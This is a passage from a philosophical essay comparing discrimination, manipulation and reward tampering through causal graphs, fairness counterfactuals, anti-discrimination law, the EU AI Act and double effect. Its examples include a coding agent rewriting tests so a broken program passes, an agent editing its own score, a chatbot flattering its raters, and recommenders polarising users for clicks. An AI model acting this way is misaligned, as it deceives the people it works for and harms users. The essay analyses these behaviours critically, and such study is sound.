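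We can test how similar the remedies are by exchanging them. Hiding the person's position from an ordinary ice-cream agent doesn't help, because as long as the agent knows that the person starts on the path, it can push them, take the short way and earn 10. If we train the admissions model on a path-specific objective, with race as the delicate state, it learns exactly what it would have learned anyway, because no prediction changes an applicant's race and so Z(a) and Z(a₀) are the same.

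Some fairness remedies also change the objective, which gives the shared-test reading some support. Jørgensen and colleagues adjust what the employer is trying to maximise, and Nabi and Shpitser limit an unfair effect while fitting the model. But the designers still have to calculate different things. For discrimination, they need to know how the decision would change if the attribute were different; for manipulation and tampering, how the reward would change if the decision had not influenced the delicate state. The shared-test reading therefore fits manipulation and tampering fairly well, but not discrimination.

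### When a lower score is a cost

Both kinds of remedy tend to lower the score the system was originally trained to maximise. Safety researchers expect this. The ice-cream agent earns 1 instead of 10, and Farquhar and colleagues say this is not a mistake, because the reward leaves out some of what we care about. Fairness researchers more often treat a lower score as a drawback, as Nilforoshan and colleagues do when a fairness rule leaves a college with fewer graduates.

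The usual reason for the difference is that the forbidden path in safety runs through the score itself. When a model passes ten copies of a trivial test, its high score doesn't mean the code works, so nothing of value is lost if the score falls. But when a student graduates, that is a real benefit to both the student and the college.

But this doesn't separate the two fields neatly. The ice-cream agent loses something real because the ice cream melts on the longer route. A recommender that stops polarising its users may lose real clicks and the income from them. And a fairness remedy can lower a score without losing anything of value, if the score measures agreement with biased reviewers who add a point for men.

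Whether a lower score is a drawback depends on what the score measures, and a real drawback can still be worth accepting. In the loan experiment, nationality did predict which loans would succeed, so a lender who ignored it would make more bad loans. The researchers still preferred the score of 0.4 because they considered it fairer.

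## Who decides which paths are forbidden

The loan experiment began with a judgement that nationality should not affect lending, and every method described so far needs a similar judgement. The philosopher Lily Hu doubts that causal analysis gives us any grounds for making one.

In *Disparate Causes, pt. II* (Phenomenal World, 2019), Hu supposes that we label the paths from race to a decision as fair or unfair, then remove the influence along the unfair ones. If the new decisions match our moral judgements, the labels seem right, but only because we already held those judgements. If they don't match, we change the labels until they do. Our views about outcomes come first in both cases, so Hu asks what the causal reasoning adds.

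In the Berkeley case, for example, people who disagree about whether the university treated women fairly can each label the path through choice of department as allowed or forbidden to match their view. If they change their minds, they can relabel the path, and nothing in the graph or the data counts against doing so.

A defender could reply that people often adjust moral principles to fit their judgements, and that this isn't circular if they sometimes adjust their judgements too. Applying labels consistently can prompt them to do so. Suppose a university calls the path race → high school → decision fair for admissions but unfair for scholarships. It then has to find a relevant difference between the two or give up one of its judgements. Causal analysis can also correct a mistaken view of the facts, as with the employer who only seemed to ignore convictions.

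Hu accepts that causal thinking can inform and clarify some of our judgements. The objection is strongest against the claim that a forbidden path *explains* why a decision is wrong. If we called the path unfair because we already thought the decision was wrong, the path gives us no further reason to think so.

Hu also thinks the causal question is sometimes irrelevant. In one recent year, Stuyvesant, an elite public high school in New York, admitted fewer than ten Black students. Hu argues that we can decide whether this is unfair by asking what such schools are for and how much racial balance matters in them. That is plausible for judging whether the outcome is unjust. But if we want to know whether the school discriminated, or what to change, it matters whether the cause was a biased admissions test or worse teaching in earlier years.

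### Which Greg?

Even after we have labelled a path unfair, we still have to decide what to compare the actual case with. Hu imagines Jamal, a Black student at the mostly Black Pomona High School, who has a grade point average (GPA) of 3.7 out of 4. To find out whether an employer treated him fairly, we ask how it would have treated him if he were white. Hu calls this white counterpart Greg and describes three versions of him:

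| Counterpart | School | GPA | Source of the adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Greg** | Pomona | 3.70 | none |
| **Greg 1** | Pomona | 3.90 | average gap between Black and white students at Pomona |
| **Greg 2** | Diamond Ranch, a mostly white school nearby | 3.82 | average gap nationwide |

Suppose an employer ranks applicants by GPA alone. Jamal has no disadvantage compared with Greg, but he is 0.20 points behind Greg 1 and 0.12 behind Greg 2. If the employer interviews everyone with a GPA of at least 3.85, it rejects Jamal but would interview Greg 1, so it discriminates by that comparison but not by the other two. If the cut-off is 3.80, it would interview Greg 2 as well.

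Hu points out that the gaps are equally well grounded in data, and that we could also use the gap across the state or among students in Jamal's year. We can't tell from the facts alone which Greg is the right one.

They do narrow the choice a little. A gap between two group averages is not the same as the effect of race on one student's grades, so we might be able to rule out some of these figures with a causal model. Comparing Jamal with different counterparts also answers different questions. Greg 1 attends Jamal's school, so comparing the two leaves out any influence of race on which school a student attends. If we have already decided that this influence is unfair, Greg 1 is the wrong comparison. But then we have used a moral judgement to select the counterfactual, as Hu says we do.

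We also have to decide when the imagined change happens. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, considers a candidate who was turned down for a job last week. We presumably don't want to know whether she would have got the job if she had lived her whole life as a member of another race, since she might then never have applied.

The US Supreme Court faced a similar problem in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), a case about a man fired for being gay. Title VII, the main federal law against employment discrimination, forbids firing someone because of their sex. The Court asked whether the outcome would have happened but for the person's sex. It described this "but-for" test as an instruction to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes".

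*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) explains that the justices disagreed about what to change. The majority compared the man with a woman attracted to men, whom the employer would not have fired, while the dissenters compared him with a woman attracted to women, whom it would also have fired.

Neither side could change the man's sex alone, because a person's sex, the sex they are attracted to and their sexual orientation are linked by definition, so that any two determine the third. The majority also changed his orientation, and the dissenters also changed the sex he is attracted to. In *What Taylor Swift and Beyoncé Teach Us About Sex and Causes*, Dembroff, Kohler-Hausmann and Sugarman (2020) criticise both sides in such cases for assuming that once we know which features to change, we can imagine a person who is otherwise similarly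 situated.

### When the effects are part of the cause

The same difficulty may affect race and sex much more widely. In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (2019), the legal scholar and sociologist Issa Kohler-Hausmann argues that the usual causal test reduces race to its outward signs, such as skin colour or a name. We can imagine changing someone's race and nothing else about them only if race is reduced in this way. But if race is socially constructed, these signs matter only because of a history that includes slavery, segregation and immigration law. Without that history and its continuing effects, the signs would not amount to race as we know it.

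Kohler-Hausmann also calls discrimination a "thick" ethical concept, one that both describes and evaluates an action, as "cruel" does. If so, we need a view about fair treatment to recognise discrimination at all, so we can't first detect it with a neutral causal test and then ask whether it is wrong.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, turn this into an objection to causal graphs. These graphs assume modularity, which means that we can change one causal mechanism without changing the others. In their example, a graph shows being Catholic as a cause of attending Sunday Mass and of believing in the Resurrection. If modularity held, we could send all Catholics to a synagogue on Saturdays instead without changing the rest of the graph. But Mass is part of what makes Catholicism the religion it is, so the relation between them is constitutive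 rather than causal, like the relation between a water molecule and its hydrogen atoms.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann say the same about sex and the choice of department at Berkeley. In our society, people see mathematics as a male subject and encourage more men than women to study it. They think such patterns are part of what sex is as a social category. The graph instead represents sex as a bodily trait that is separate from these patterns and causes them.

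Their example of earlobes shows why this matters morally. If an admissions officer rejects everyone with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them, that is irrational and perhaps unkind, but it isn't wrong in the way that rejecting women is. If society also steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics and treated them as less suited to it, rejecting them would be much more like sex discrimination. The arrow earlobes → decision is the same in both societies, but the other effects of earlobes are different.

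If this is right, we can't judge the direct path from sex to a decision without looking at the indirect ones. That is a serious problem for any account on which a single forbidden path is enough to make an act wrong.

It is less clear that the argument makes the counterfactuals meaningless. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object that if women and men applied to mathematics at equal rates, sex would no longer mean what it does now. But we can ask how a department would have treated one woman's application if a man had sent it and society were otherwise unchanged. An average effect can combine the answers for many applicants. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann agree that we can imagine changing one person this way, but deny that this isolates the effect of sex from the social meanings attached to it.

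Even people who think race is a cause in the ordinary sense face a related problem. In Phenomenal World's *Direct Effects* (2020), Hu compares two graphs of how race affects wages. One has a single arrow from race to wages. The other adds a node for a worker's position in a racially divided labour market. Both can be true, because they differ only in how much detail they show. Suppose Black workers earn $5 an hour less than white workers, and $3 of this comes from the divided labour market. The direct effect is then $5 in the first graph and $2 in the second. By adding more nodes, a researcher could reduce the direct effect to zero, so that there would appear to be no discrimination.

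This is a strong objection to equating discrimination with the direct effect of race, but a rule about paths can avoid it. If we call the path through the labour market unfair, the forbidden influence is $5 in both graphs. The result then depends on how the path is labelled instead of how detailed the graph is, so it matters who chooses the labels.

### Perceptions, signals and levels of description

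In 2011, the statisticians James Greiner and Donald Rubin proposed changing what a decision-maker believes about a person's race instead of changing the race itself. This fits the résumé experiments, which change the applicant's name and leave their history alone.

In a second paper, *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (2024), Hu and Kohler-Hausmann ask what such a perception contains. In their example, a prosecutor reads the files of two people, one Black and one white, neither of whom has been arrested before. If the prosecutor knows that Black people face a higher risk of arrest, the Black person's clean record is more surprising, so the same information means something different to the prosecutor in each file. Telling the prosecutor that police arrested both people in a poor, mostly Black neighbourhood would create a similar difference, because the white person's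 presence there would be less expected.

Gaebler and colleagues found that prosecutors in one area charged Black and white people at similar rates when their files were similar, and took this as evidence that race had little effect on charging. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that this conclusion depends on the moral premise that prosecutors ought to treat people with the same number of arrests alike. Someone might think instead that prosecutors should allow for discriminatory policing, which makes an arrest weaker evidence against a Black person. On that view, equal charging rates could be unfair to Black people, and a higher rate for white people might not be discrimination.

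Weinberger prefers to say that these experiments change a signal of race. A name is useful to the researcher only because employers treat it as information about the applicant's race. The researcher doesn't need to know which member of a hiring committee noticed the name, or when. Describing the experiments this way also keeps race itself in the graph, where it can help explain the applicant's qualifications, which the current employer's perception of race cannot do.

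The reply works well for names on résumés. But Mossé and colleagues worry that it has to treat every troublesome feature, including schooling and social position, as a signal of race rather than part of it. Race would then be little more than appearance and ancestry, which is the view the critics rejected. Weinberger also says that whether something counts as a signal of race is partly a normative question, so this proposal doesn't remove the need for moral judgement either.

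Mossé and colleagues offer a different solution, based on describing the same thing at two levels. They borrow the example of a bird trained to peck at anything red. We can say the bird pecked at an object because it was crimson, or because it was red. These causes don't compete, and we can't change an object from red to blue without changing its exact shade. The problem arises only if we put "red" and "crimson" in one graph as though they were separate variables.

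They therefore use two causal models and a rule, called an alignment, that maps detailed descriptions to general ones. For example, crimson and scarlet both count as red. The general model is good if it is causally consistent with the detailed one, which means that changing crimson to cyan and then describing the result in general terms gives the same answer as changing red to blue. If the bird pecked at crimson objects but not scarlet ones, the general model would fail this test.

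In the same way, race can be a general description of someone's ancestry, appearance, name, schooling and social position. Changing a person's race in the general model means changing some of these features in the detailed one. Race can then be a cause even if its supposed effects are part of it, because the two levels never appear in the same graph. This answers the claim that causal models can't represent discrimination at all.

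A causal analysis does not determine which comparisons to make, as Mossé and colleagues acknowledge. Changing "Greg" to "Jamal" on a résumé may have a different effect from changing "Harvard" to "Howard", although both changes suggest a different race. Someone has to decide how to combine such effects into one effect of race, and how much inconsistency between them to tolerate. Mossé and colleagues think both choices are partly normative.

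Mossé and colleagues describe an experiment in which a man and a woman interview for the same job, both wearing skirts and make-up. Suppose the employer rejects only the man. One side says this reveals discrimination, because only gender differed. The other says that clothing norms are part of gender, so a fair comparison would put the man in a suit. They point out that a researcher can agree that clothing is part of gender and still choose skirts for both, if the researcher thinks men who break the norms deserve the same treatment as women who follow them. The design of the experiment then depends on a view about who should receive equal treatment.

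The critics' claim that causal models misdescribe race therefore has a good answer, but that answer doesn't resolve the circularity objection. Hu takes the objection further in *Sex Discrimination, Normativity, and Begging the Causal Question* (2025), which argues, according to its abstract on PhilPeople, that people who try to settle whether sex caused an outcome end up assuming what they set out to prove.

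### Does the objection apply to preferences and rewards?

The circularity objection applies to manipulation with little change. The cases of Bob, the convert to conspiracy theories, and Diana, the reluctant exerciser, had the same causal structure but seemed to deserve different verdicts. We reached those verdicts first and only then looked for a more detailed graph in which their paths differed, which is the procedure Hu describes.

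The argument about social construction applies less directly to preferences. A person's preferences come from parents, friends, advertisements and everything they have read, so there may be no "real" preferences underneath these influences. But this is a claim about what caused the preferences, and a causal graph can easily represent it by placing the earlier influences further upstream.

Some preferences do seem to partly consist of the activities that sustain them. Part of being a football fan, for example, is following the team's results. If a recommender stops showing a fan any football news, it may cause them to lose interest, but it also removes part of being a fan. An arrow from posts to interests would then mix a causal relation with a constitutive one, as the arrow from being Catholic to attending Mass does.

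This is a smaller problem than the one for race, because researchers can randomly assign the posts people see but not their race. They can measure people's opinions, show them different posts and measure their opinions again. The earlier opinions were formed before people saw the posts, so the two are separate variables however the opinions came about. With manipulation, we can often find out what the influence was, and the main difficulty is deciding whether it was acceptable.

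The boundaries of a reward channel made of code and sensors are even easier to identify, because engineers built it for a purpose and can list its parts. If an agent changes the file that computes its reward, we don't need a theory of social categories to say what is part of that file and what isn't.

The boundary becomes less clear when people give the reward. Suppose a chatbot explains statistics so well that the person rating it learns to spot mistakes and gives stricter ratings afterwards. Another chatbot flatters its rater, who becomes more generous. Both have changed the reward channel along the same path:

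- answer → rater's judgement → later ratings

The developer would probably welcome the first change and object to the second. To allow the first and forbid the second, the developer has to decide which changes to a person's judgement are improvements. This turns the question about tampering into one about manipulation, with the same risk of choosing labels to fit a verdict already reached.

### Another race, another feed, an untouched reward

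In all three cases, we compare what happened with a baseline, but some baselines are harder to find than others. For discrimination, the baseline is the same person, but of another race. We never observe this baseline, and it has several versions, as the three Gregs illustrate.

For a recommender, the obvious baseline is no recommendation. But a service with millions of posts has to show them in some order, and a user who closes the app will read or watch something else. Suppose we measure a user's hostility to an opposing political party on a scale from 0 to 100. It was 50 before they joined the service, and after a month with the recommender it is 60. We might then compare this figure with several others:

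| Baseline | Hostility after a month | Recommender's influence |
|---|---|---|
| **The user's starting point** | 50 | +10 |
| **Newest posts first** | 57 | +3 |
| **Random posts** | 54 | +6 |
| **No app** | 48 | +12 |

We could ask "which feed?" just as Hu asks "which Greg?", and the facts don't settle either question. But researchers can estimate every figure in this table by assigning groups of users to different feeds. People who disagree about the recommender could therefore agree on all the numbers and argue only about which comparison matters, whereas in Jamal's case they would have to argue about the numbers too.

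For tampering, the baseline is the reward function as it would have been if the agent had left it alone. When the function is a program, engineers can keep a copy and rescore the agent's work with it, which gives a more exact comparison than is possible for discrimination or manipulation.

But an untouched copy isn't always the right baseline. In the grid with rocks and diamonds, the original program would reward the agent for gathering rocks, so the better baseline is the program as the user would have corrected it. That correction depends on what the designers intended. We can usually ask them, but nobody can tell us with similar authority what Jamal's grades would have been.

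### Lawmakers, users and designers

In practice, the law settles many of the labels for discrimination. US law recognises two main kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute, and the but-for test in *Bostock* is one way to establish it. Disparate impact means using a rule or test that disadvantages one group without a good enough reason, even if nobody considered race or sex.

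A decision can be disparate treatment even if it fails the but-for test. As Hu and Kohler-Hausmann note, Title VII also covers cases where race or sex was a "motivating factor", even if other factors motivated the decision too. Suppose an employer rejects an applicant both because she is Black and because she lacks a required licence, and either reason would have been enough. Changing her race would not have changed the decision, so race was not a but-for cause. But race was still one of the employer's reasons, and the law can count that as discrimination.

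*Disparate Causes, pt. I* (Hu, Phenomenal World, 2019) describes the three stages a disparate impact claim usually goes through. First, the plaintiff shows that a practice disproportionately affects a racial minority. The company then answers that the practice serves a legitimate business purpose. Finally, the plaintiff can propose an alternative that serves the same purpose with less effect on the group. If there is one, the company must adopt it.

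Under this procedure, a path's legal status depends on what else the employer could do. Suppose two employers use the same test, and race affects the scores through schooling. If a fairer test would serve the first employer equally well but would not suit the second's work, only the first has to switch tests, even though the path race → schooling → test score → job is the same for both.

The government's willingness to pursue such claims can also change. In April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against disparate impact. The order could not repeal Title VII, which Congress amended in 1991 to include disparate impact and which lets employees sue on their own. But it made government action against these indirect paths less likely, even though race's effects on schooling and test scores had not changed.

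In US constitutional law, courts decide which distinctions by sex are allowed. *Sex, Causation, and Algorithms* discusses the Virginia Military Institute, a public college that may not use sex as a proxy for whether someone has the will and capacity to succeed there. It may, however, set different physical training requirements for men and women, because courts allow distinctions that follow "real differences" between the sexes. According to the article, it is surprisingly unclear which distinctions qualify.

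The law that most directly addresses manipulation is Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the technique seriously distorts someone's behaviour, or aims to, by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision that they would not otherwise have made and that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

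This comes close to describing a forbidden path:

- technique → impaired ability to decide → decision → significant harm

It also contains a but-for test, which compares the person's decision with the one they would otherwise have made. It covers distortion that is either an aim or a result, so a company can't defend itself merely by saying it never meant to distort anyone's behaviour.

But the path alone does not violate this ban. If the same technique impaired the same person's judgement but led to a harmless purchase, the ban would not apply. The chatbot that covertly argued about economic policy would probably fall outside it too, since it barely moved opinion and caused no obvious harm. Many philosophers would still call what it did manipulation.

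US employment law requires less harm before a forbidden influence becomes illegal. In *Muldrow v. City of St. Louis* (2024), the Supreme Court held that an employee who challenges a job transfer as discriminatory must show some harm, but the harm need not be significant.

Article 5 also bans systems that exploit a person's age, disability or social or economic situation to distort their behaviour in a harmful way, even if the systems use no hidden or deceptive technique. This ban would matter for models that learn to single out vulnerable users, because the same words might be harmless to everyone else. Under this ban, whether an influence is forbidden depends on who receives it as well as the path it takes.

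For reward tampering, the designers mostly decide which paths are forbidden. They say what the reward is meant to measure and which parts of the system the agent must leave alone, and they can lift a ban. But if an agent breaks into another company's computer to raise its score, their permission doesn't make it acceptable. They also can't consent on behalf of users whom a chatbot misleads to get better ratings.

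The people affected by the other two bans, on manipulation and discrimination, have less power to lift them. A smoker can ask a hypnotist to use techniques that would be manipulative without consent. But an employer can't give itself permission to discriminate, and under Title VII an employee can't sign away protection against discrimination in advance.

These differences affect how much the circularity objection matters. When designers relabel a path because they dislike what an agent did, they are stating more precisely what they wanted, which is the standard for tampering. But a legislature that relabels a path from race to a decision can be wrong about what is fair even though it has the authority to make the law, as lawmakers in the American South were when they required racial segregation.

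## What makes each of the three wrong

A legislature can ban an influence that wrongs nobody and permit one that wrongs many people, so who made a ban doesn't explain why the influence is wrong. If discrimination, manipulation and reward tampering are one kind of wrong, the best explanations of why each is wrong should share something that involves the causal path.

### Why discrimination is wrong

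The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* entry describes an employer who fires a woman because he dislikes women. He convincingly blames her performance, so nobody learns the real reason. She soon finds a better-paid job, and the firing doesn't worsen the position of women in general. Many people would say he still wronged her.

Philosophers who explain the wrong of discrimination by its harm have trouble with this case. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen holds such a view and gives extra weight to harm to people who are already badly off. That explains why discrimination against a disadvantaged group seems worse, but the extra weight makes no difference here because there is no overall harm. One reply is that the employer has a bad character but did nothing wrong. Another, which draws on Richard Arneson, is that a rule against discrimination does the most good if people follow it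 even in the rare harmless cases.

Benjamin Eidelson (2015) argues that discrimination is wrong because it disrespects the victim as a person. He holds that respecting people as equals includes giving their interests the same weight as anyone else's. The employer discounts the woman's interests because of her sex, which is no reason to discount them, so he wrongs her even if she ends up better off.

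Deborah Hellman argues that discrimination is wrong because of the message it sends. Firing someone for being a woman demeans her because of how employers have treated women in the past, while firing someone for having a three-syllable surname does not demean them. She adds that only a person with power over the victim can demean them in this way. Critics imagine a tourist who uses a foreign word without knowing that it is a slur. If nobody is hurt, it is unclear why the word's meaning alone should make using it wrong.

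Sophia Moreau thinks discrimination fails to treat people as equals. It can do this by keeping a group in a lower social position, by denying people something they need to take part in society as equals, or by taking away what she calls deliberative freedom, the freedom to decide how to live without always having to treat one's race or sex as a drawback.

None of these explanations says that discrimination is wrong because of a causal path. But paths do help distinguish direct discrimination from indirect discrimination. Suppose one employer fires a woman because of a bias against women that he is unaware of, and another fires her under a rule that all staff must be at least 5′10″ tall:

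- sex → employer's perception of her sex → firing
- sex → height → firing

She loses the same job either way, and neither employer means to disadvantage women. The two cases are close to the matched pair that the shared-wrong reading needs. Eidelson counts only the first case as discrimination. Hellman thinks the first demeans women, while an indirect case can be wrong because it compounds an earlier injustice. Moreau thinks both can show disrespect, since the second employer may be negligent about women's interests.

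Now suppose that every woman on the staff is shorter than 5′10″ and every man is taller. Under the height rule, the employer then fires the same people as under an open ban on women, although the employer's perception of anyone's sex is still not on the causal path to the firings. It is hard to believe that these women have a much weaker complaint than women fired under the ban. If the two original cases seemed different, part of the reason may be that tall women kept their jobs under the height rule and short men lost theirs.

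### Why manipulation is wrong

Harm doesn't fully explain what is wrong with manipulation either. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation, Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into staying away. He may well have done the right thing. But it would have been better to do it without manipulation, so his method is still somewhat objectionable even though it benefited her.

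The same case is a problem for the view that manipulation is wrong because it undermines autonomy, a person's ability to run their own life. Irving is helping Tonya carry out her own decision. A defender of this view can reply that Irving interferes with her autonomy now in order to protect it later. Sarah Buss thinks autonomy has little to do with why manipulation is wrong. She argues that manipulators usually leave the choice to their targets, and that some manipulation, such as in courtship, is harmless or even valuable.

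Other philosophers say that a manipulator treats a person as a thing. Claudia Mills writes that manipulators are interested in reasons only as "causal levers", so they will use a bad reason if it works. Massimo Renzo argues that manipulators exploit their victims' reasoning for their own ends rather than switching it off. This applies to Irving too, because he imposes on Tonya the aim of keeping to her decision.

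Sophie Gibert rejects all these explanations. She argues that wrongful manipulation is wrong only because it infringes some other right, such as one that would exist even if we had no concept of manipulation. If she is correct, manipulation has no distinctive wrong that it could share with discrimination.

If she isn't, discrimination and manipulation do have something in common. Eidelson and Renzo both appeal to respect for persons, and Moreau's deliberative freedom is closely related to autonomy. Someone could argue on this basis that both wrongs are failures of respect. But so are many lies and thefts, and the argument doesn't depend on causal paths. It also groups manipulation with discrimination, whereas in the causal graphs manipulation resembles tampering.

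### Whom tampering wrongs

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to repair a program, and the agent rewrites the tests so that the broken program passes. The company is the agent's principal, the person or organisation it acts for. The agent has evaded the company's instructions and misled it about the work. If the company releases the program and customers lose their files, those customers also have grounds for complaint.

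If the agent repairs the program perfectly but also edits its own score, the company still gets the repair it wanted. It can complain only that the agent disregarded its instructions or made the score useless for checking the work. The strength of this complaint depends on whether the company was entitled to have its instructions followed. A lender that used a scoring program to reward an agent for rejecting Black applicants could hardly say that the agent wronged it by corrupting that program.

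Finally, suppose researchers build a game to test whether an agent will edit its own score. The agent edits it, and the researchers notice and record the result. Nobody has lost anything or believed anything false, so it is hard to name anyone the agent has wronged.

All three agents raised their scores by changing how the score was produced, but in one case this wronged the company and its customers, and in another it wronged nobody. Tampering is therefore better understood as a way for a system to fail, which often leads to wrongs such as deception or breach of trust.

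We might also doubt that a program can wrong anyone, since it may not be responsible for what it does. In that case, the people who built or deployed it commit the wrong. The Encyclopedia's entry on manipulation mentions a similar option, calling an algorithm manipulative if its designer took too little care to prevent manipulation. Many cases of all three would then share the fault of carelessness, but this wouldn't distinguish them from careless work on bridges or medicines.

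### Harm as a means

The best case for a shared wrong comes from moral theories on which it matters how a harm comes about. Frances Kamm's *Who Turned the Trolley?* asks whether the constraint on harming people for a greater good applies to only some ways of harming them. If it does, two acts with the same results could differ morally because of their causal structure.

The best-known theory of this kind is the doctrine of double effect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* entry, it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a side effect of doing good when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means. The usual example compares two bombers who will kill the same number of civilians. One bombs civilians to frighten the enemy into surrendering, while the other bombs a military target and foresees that civilians nearby will die:

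- terror bombing → civilian deaths → surrender
- tactical bombing → destroyed target → military advantage
- tactical bombing → civilian deaths

Many people think that only the terror bomber acts wrongly, provided that the tactical bomber has an important enough aim and tries to minimize deaths. One traditional version of the doctrine of double effect explicitly forbids bringing about the good effect through the bad one, which is a rule about causal paths.

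The lenient ban in safety research distinguishes means from side effects, as the doctrine of double effect does. The doctrine could therefore explain what is wrong with both manipulation and reward tampering, if the tampering harms someone.

A literal version of the rule permits too much, however. Suppose you push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save five people further down the track:

- push → collision → trolley stops → five people live
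- push → collision → man dies

When a man is pushed off a footbridge to stop a trolley, his body stops it, and the five people on the track would live even if he survived. His death isn't on the causal path to saving them, so a rule against using death as a means would allow the push, even though most people think pushing him is wrong.

Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, fixes this by applying the doctrine whenever we deliberately affect someone to further our purposes and this harms them, even if the harm itself is no use to us. In his view, such acts are harder to justify because they presume that the victim is available for our purposes. This version suits manipulation well. A recommender that polarises a user for clicks gains from changing her opinions. If she then falls out with her family, that harm came from using her, even though the recommender gains nothing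 from it.

### Does the causal route matter?

Nye (2014), in *On the Equivalence of Trolleys and Transplants*, argues that the difference between harm as a means and harm as a side effect is an illusion. His two cases are diverting a trolley from five children onto one, and killing one child to transplant his organs into five others. In a survey he cites, 90% of people thought it permissible to divert the trolley and 92% thought it wrong to perform the transplant. Nye goes from one case to the other in eleven small steps and argues that none of them makes a moral difference.

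In the first step, the switch moves a piece of track instead of turning the trolley. This saves the five but sends a second trolley into the one child. Some philosophers have thought it easier to justify redirecting an existing threat than creating a new one. Nye tests this with a choice between two ways of saving the five. Diverting the first trolley kills two children, while moving the track kills only one. If the causal difference mattered enough to make one method permissible and the other wrong, we should kill the two, and Nye asks how we would explain that to their parents.

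He also considers whether each step might make a small difference that adds up. At least one of the eleven steps would then account for at least an eleventh of the total. Each child in his examples would otherwise live another 77 years, so he asks whether any step could justify exposing an extra child to a 1/11 risk of death, or taking seven years from that child's life. He thinks that none could, and that these causal differences are as irrelevant as the colour of a victim's skin.

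Similarly, suppose a company is choosing between a recommender that would polarise two users as a side effect of showing them what they like and another that would polarise one user to get more clicks. If everything else is equal, the company would have trouble justifying the first recommender to the additional user it polarises.

Still, safety researchers have good reason to care about the difference, because a system that gains by changing people has an incentive to get better at it, while one that changes them by accident does not. Nye accepts that real acts of intended and unintended harm often differ greatly, because the probabilities of harm and benefit differ. So even if the path makes no moral difference in itself, a lenient ban can be good engineering, justified by the harm that is likely to follow from the path it forbids.

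Nye's argument implies that killing one to save five is either permissible in both cases or wrong in both. It doesn't settle which, though he leans toward the second view. In another paper, *Objective Double Effect and the Avoidance of Narcissism*, he defends a form of double effect and argues that a benefit to some people counts for less, or not at all, if it comes at the expense of others.

This version doesn't depend on anyone's intentions. Nye argues that morality can only tell us to do what we can choose to do, and that we can't choose our intentions. Suppose a billionaire offers to pay you a million dollars tonight if you intend to drink a mildly harmful toxin tomorrow, whether or not you then drink it. You can't form the intention just to get the money, because you know you'll have no reason to drink the toxin once you've been paid.

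It also covers harms that other people cause. If you see someone creeping up to push the man in front of the trolley, you shouldn't keep quiet to save the five. Nye thinks a rule that only forbade pushing him yourself would serve more to keep you blameless than to protect the man.

Of the theories discussed here, double effect comes closest to a moral theory about causal paths, and it applies naturally to manipulation. A company couldn't justify making its users anxious by pointing to the income their anxiety brings in. But double effect doesn't explain why discrimination is wrong. Nye distinguishes benefiting some people *at the expense* of others from benefiting some *instead* of others, as when a rescuer saves five swimmers and leaves one. An employer who hires a man and rejects an equally qualified woman benefits him instead of her. Her loss doesn't produce his gain, since he would get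 the job even if she had never applied. Double effect therefore treats much ordinary discrimination as the kind of harm that is easier to justify.

### What a system intends

Most versions of double effect do depend on intentions, and people's judgements about intentions are unreliable because they can depend on whether the act seems wrong. Suppose someone diverts a trolley away from a rare wildflower and kills a railway worker. Many people would say he killed the worker intentionally. They are less likely to say so if he diverted the trolley to save five people, although the worker's death is a side effect in both cases. Explanations that appeal to intention are therefore open to the circularity objection too.

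A formal definition of intention might avoid the problem. Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner proposed one for causal models in 2018, and *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) revised it. On the older definition, a system intends an outcome only if it is among the best possible outcomes for the system. This has an odd result when a video recommender earns the most from viewers who fall asleep with the app running. The recommender then intends viewers to keep watching if they fall asleep but not if they stay awake, even though it can't make anyone fall asleep.

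Ward and colleagues start from a simpler idea, that you intend an outcome if you would have no reason to prefer your action once another action was guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. He wouldn't start the fire if the money were coming anyway, so he intends to get the money. But he doesn't intend to destroy the car, because he would start the fire even if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

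For a system that follows policy π, the test is whether there is some other policy π′ for which

expected utility of π ≤ expected utility of π′, with the outcome fixed as π would have caused it

Someone can act for several reasons, so several outcomes sometimes have to be fixed together. The definition then requires the smallest set that works, to exclude side effects. It also allows an outcome to be intended in some situations and not in others.

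A control incentive requires only that influencing the variable would change the system's utility, whereas intention concerns why the system chose what it did. The recommender from an earlier example shows how a system can have one without the other. Each pair of numbers gives the expected clicks from a moderate user and from a polarised one. Polarising posts always polarise the user.

| | Balanced posts | Polarising posts | Best choice | Control incentive on opinions? | Intends to polarise? |
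|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original example** | 5, 3 | 4, 8 | polarising | yes | no |
| **Polarised users click on everything** | 5, 8 | 4, 8 | polarising | yes | yes |
| **Balanced posts are more popular** | 9, 12 | 4, 8 | balanced | yes | no |

In the second row, balanced posts would also earn 8 if the user were going to be polarised anyway. The recommender would then have no reason to prefer polarising posts, so it intends to polarise the user.

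In the first row, a polarised user clicks on only 3 balanced posts, so the recommender would show polarising posts even if the user were going to be polarised anyway. By the definition, it doesn't intend the polarisation. Yet if polarising posts had left users moderate, those posts would have got 4 clicks, and the recommender would have chosen balanced posts. The change in the user's opinions is surely part of why it chose the polarising posts. So the intention test can miss a case that looks like manipulation, while the control-incentive test also picks out the recommender in the third row, even though that recommender leaves the user's opinions alone.

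We can't tell these cases apart by their graphs. Ward and colleagues prove that intention requires the same path as a control incentive. If intention makes an influence wrong, then the path alone is not enough to make it wrong.

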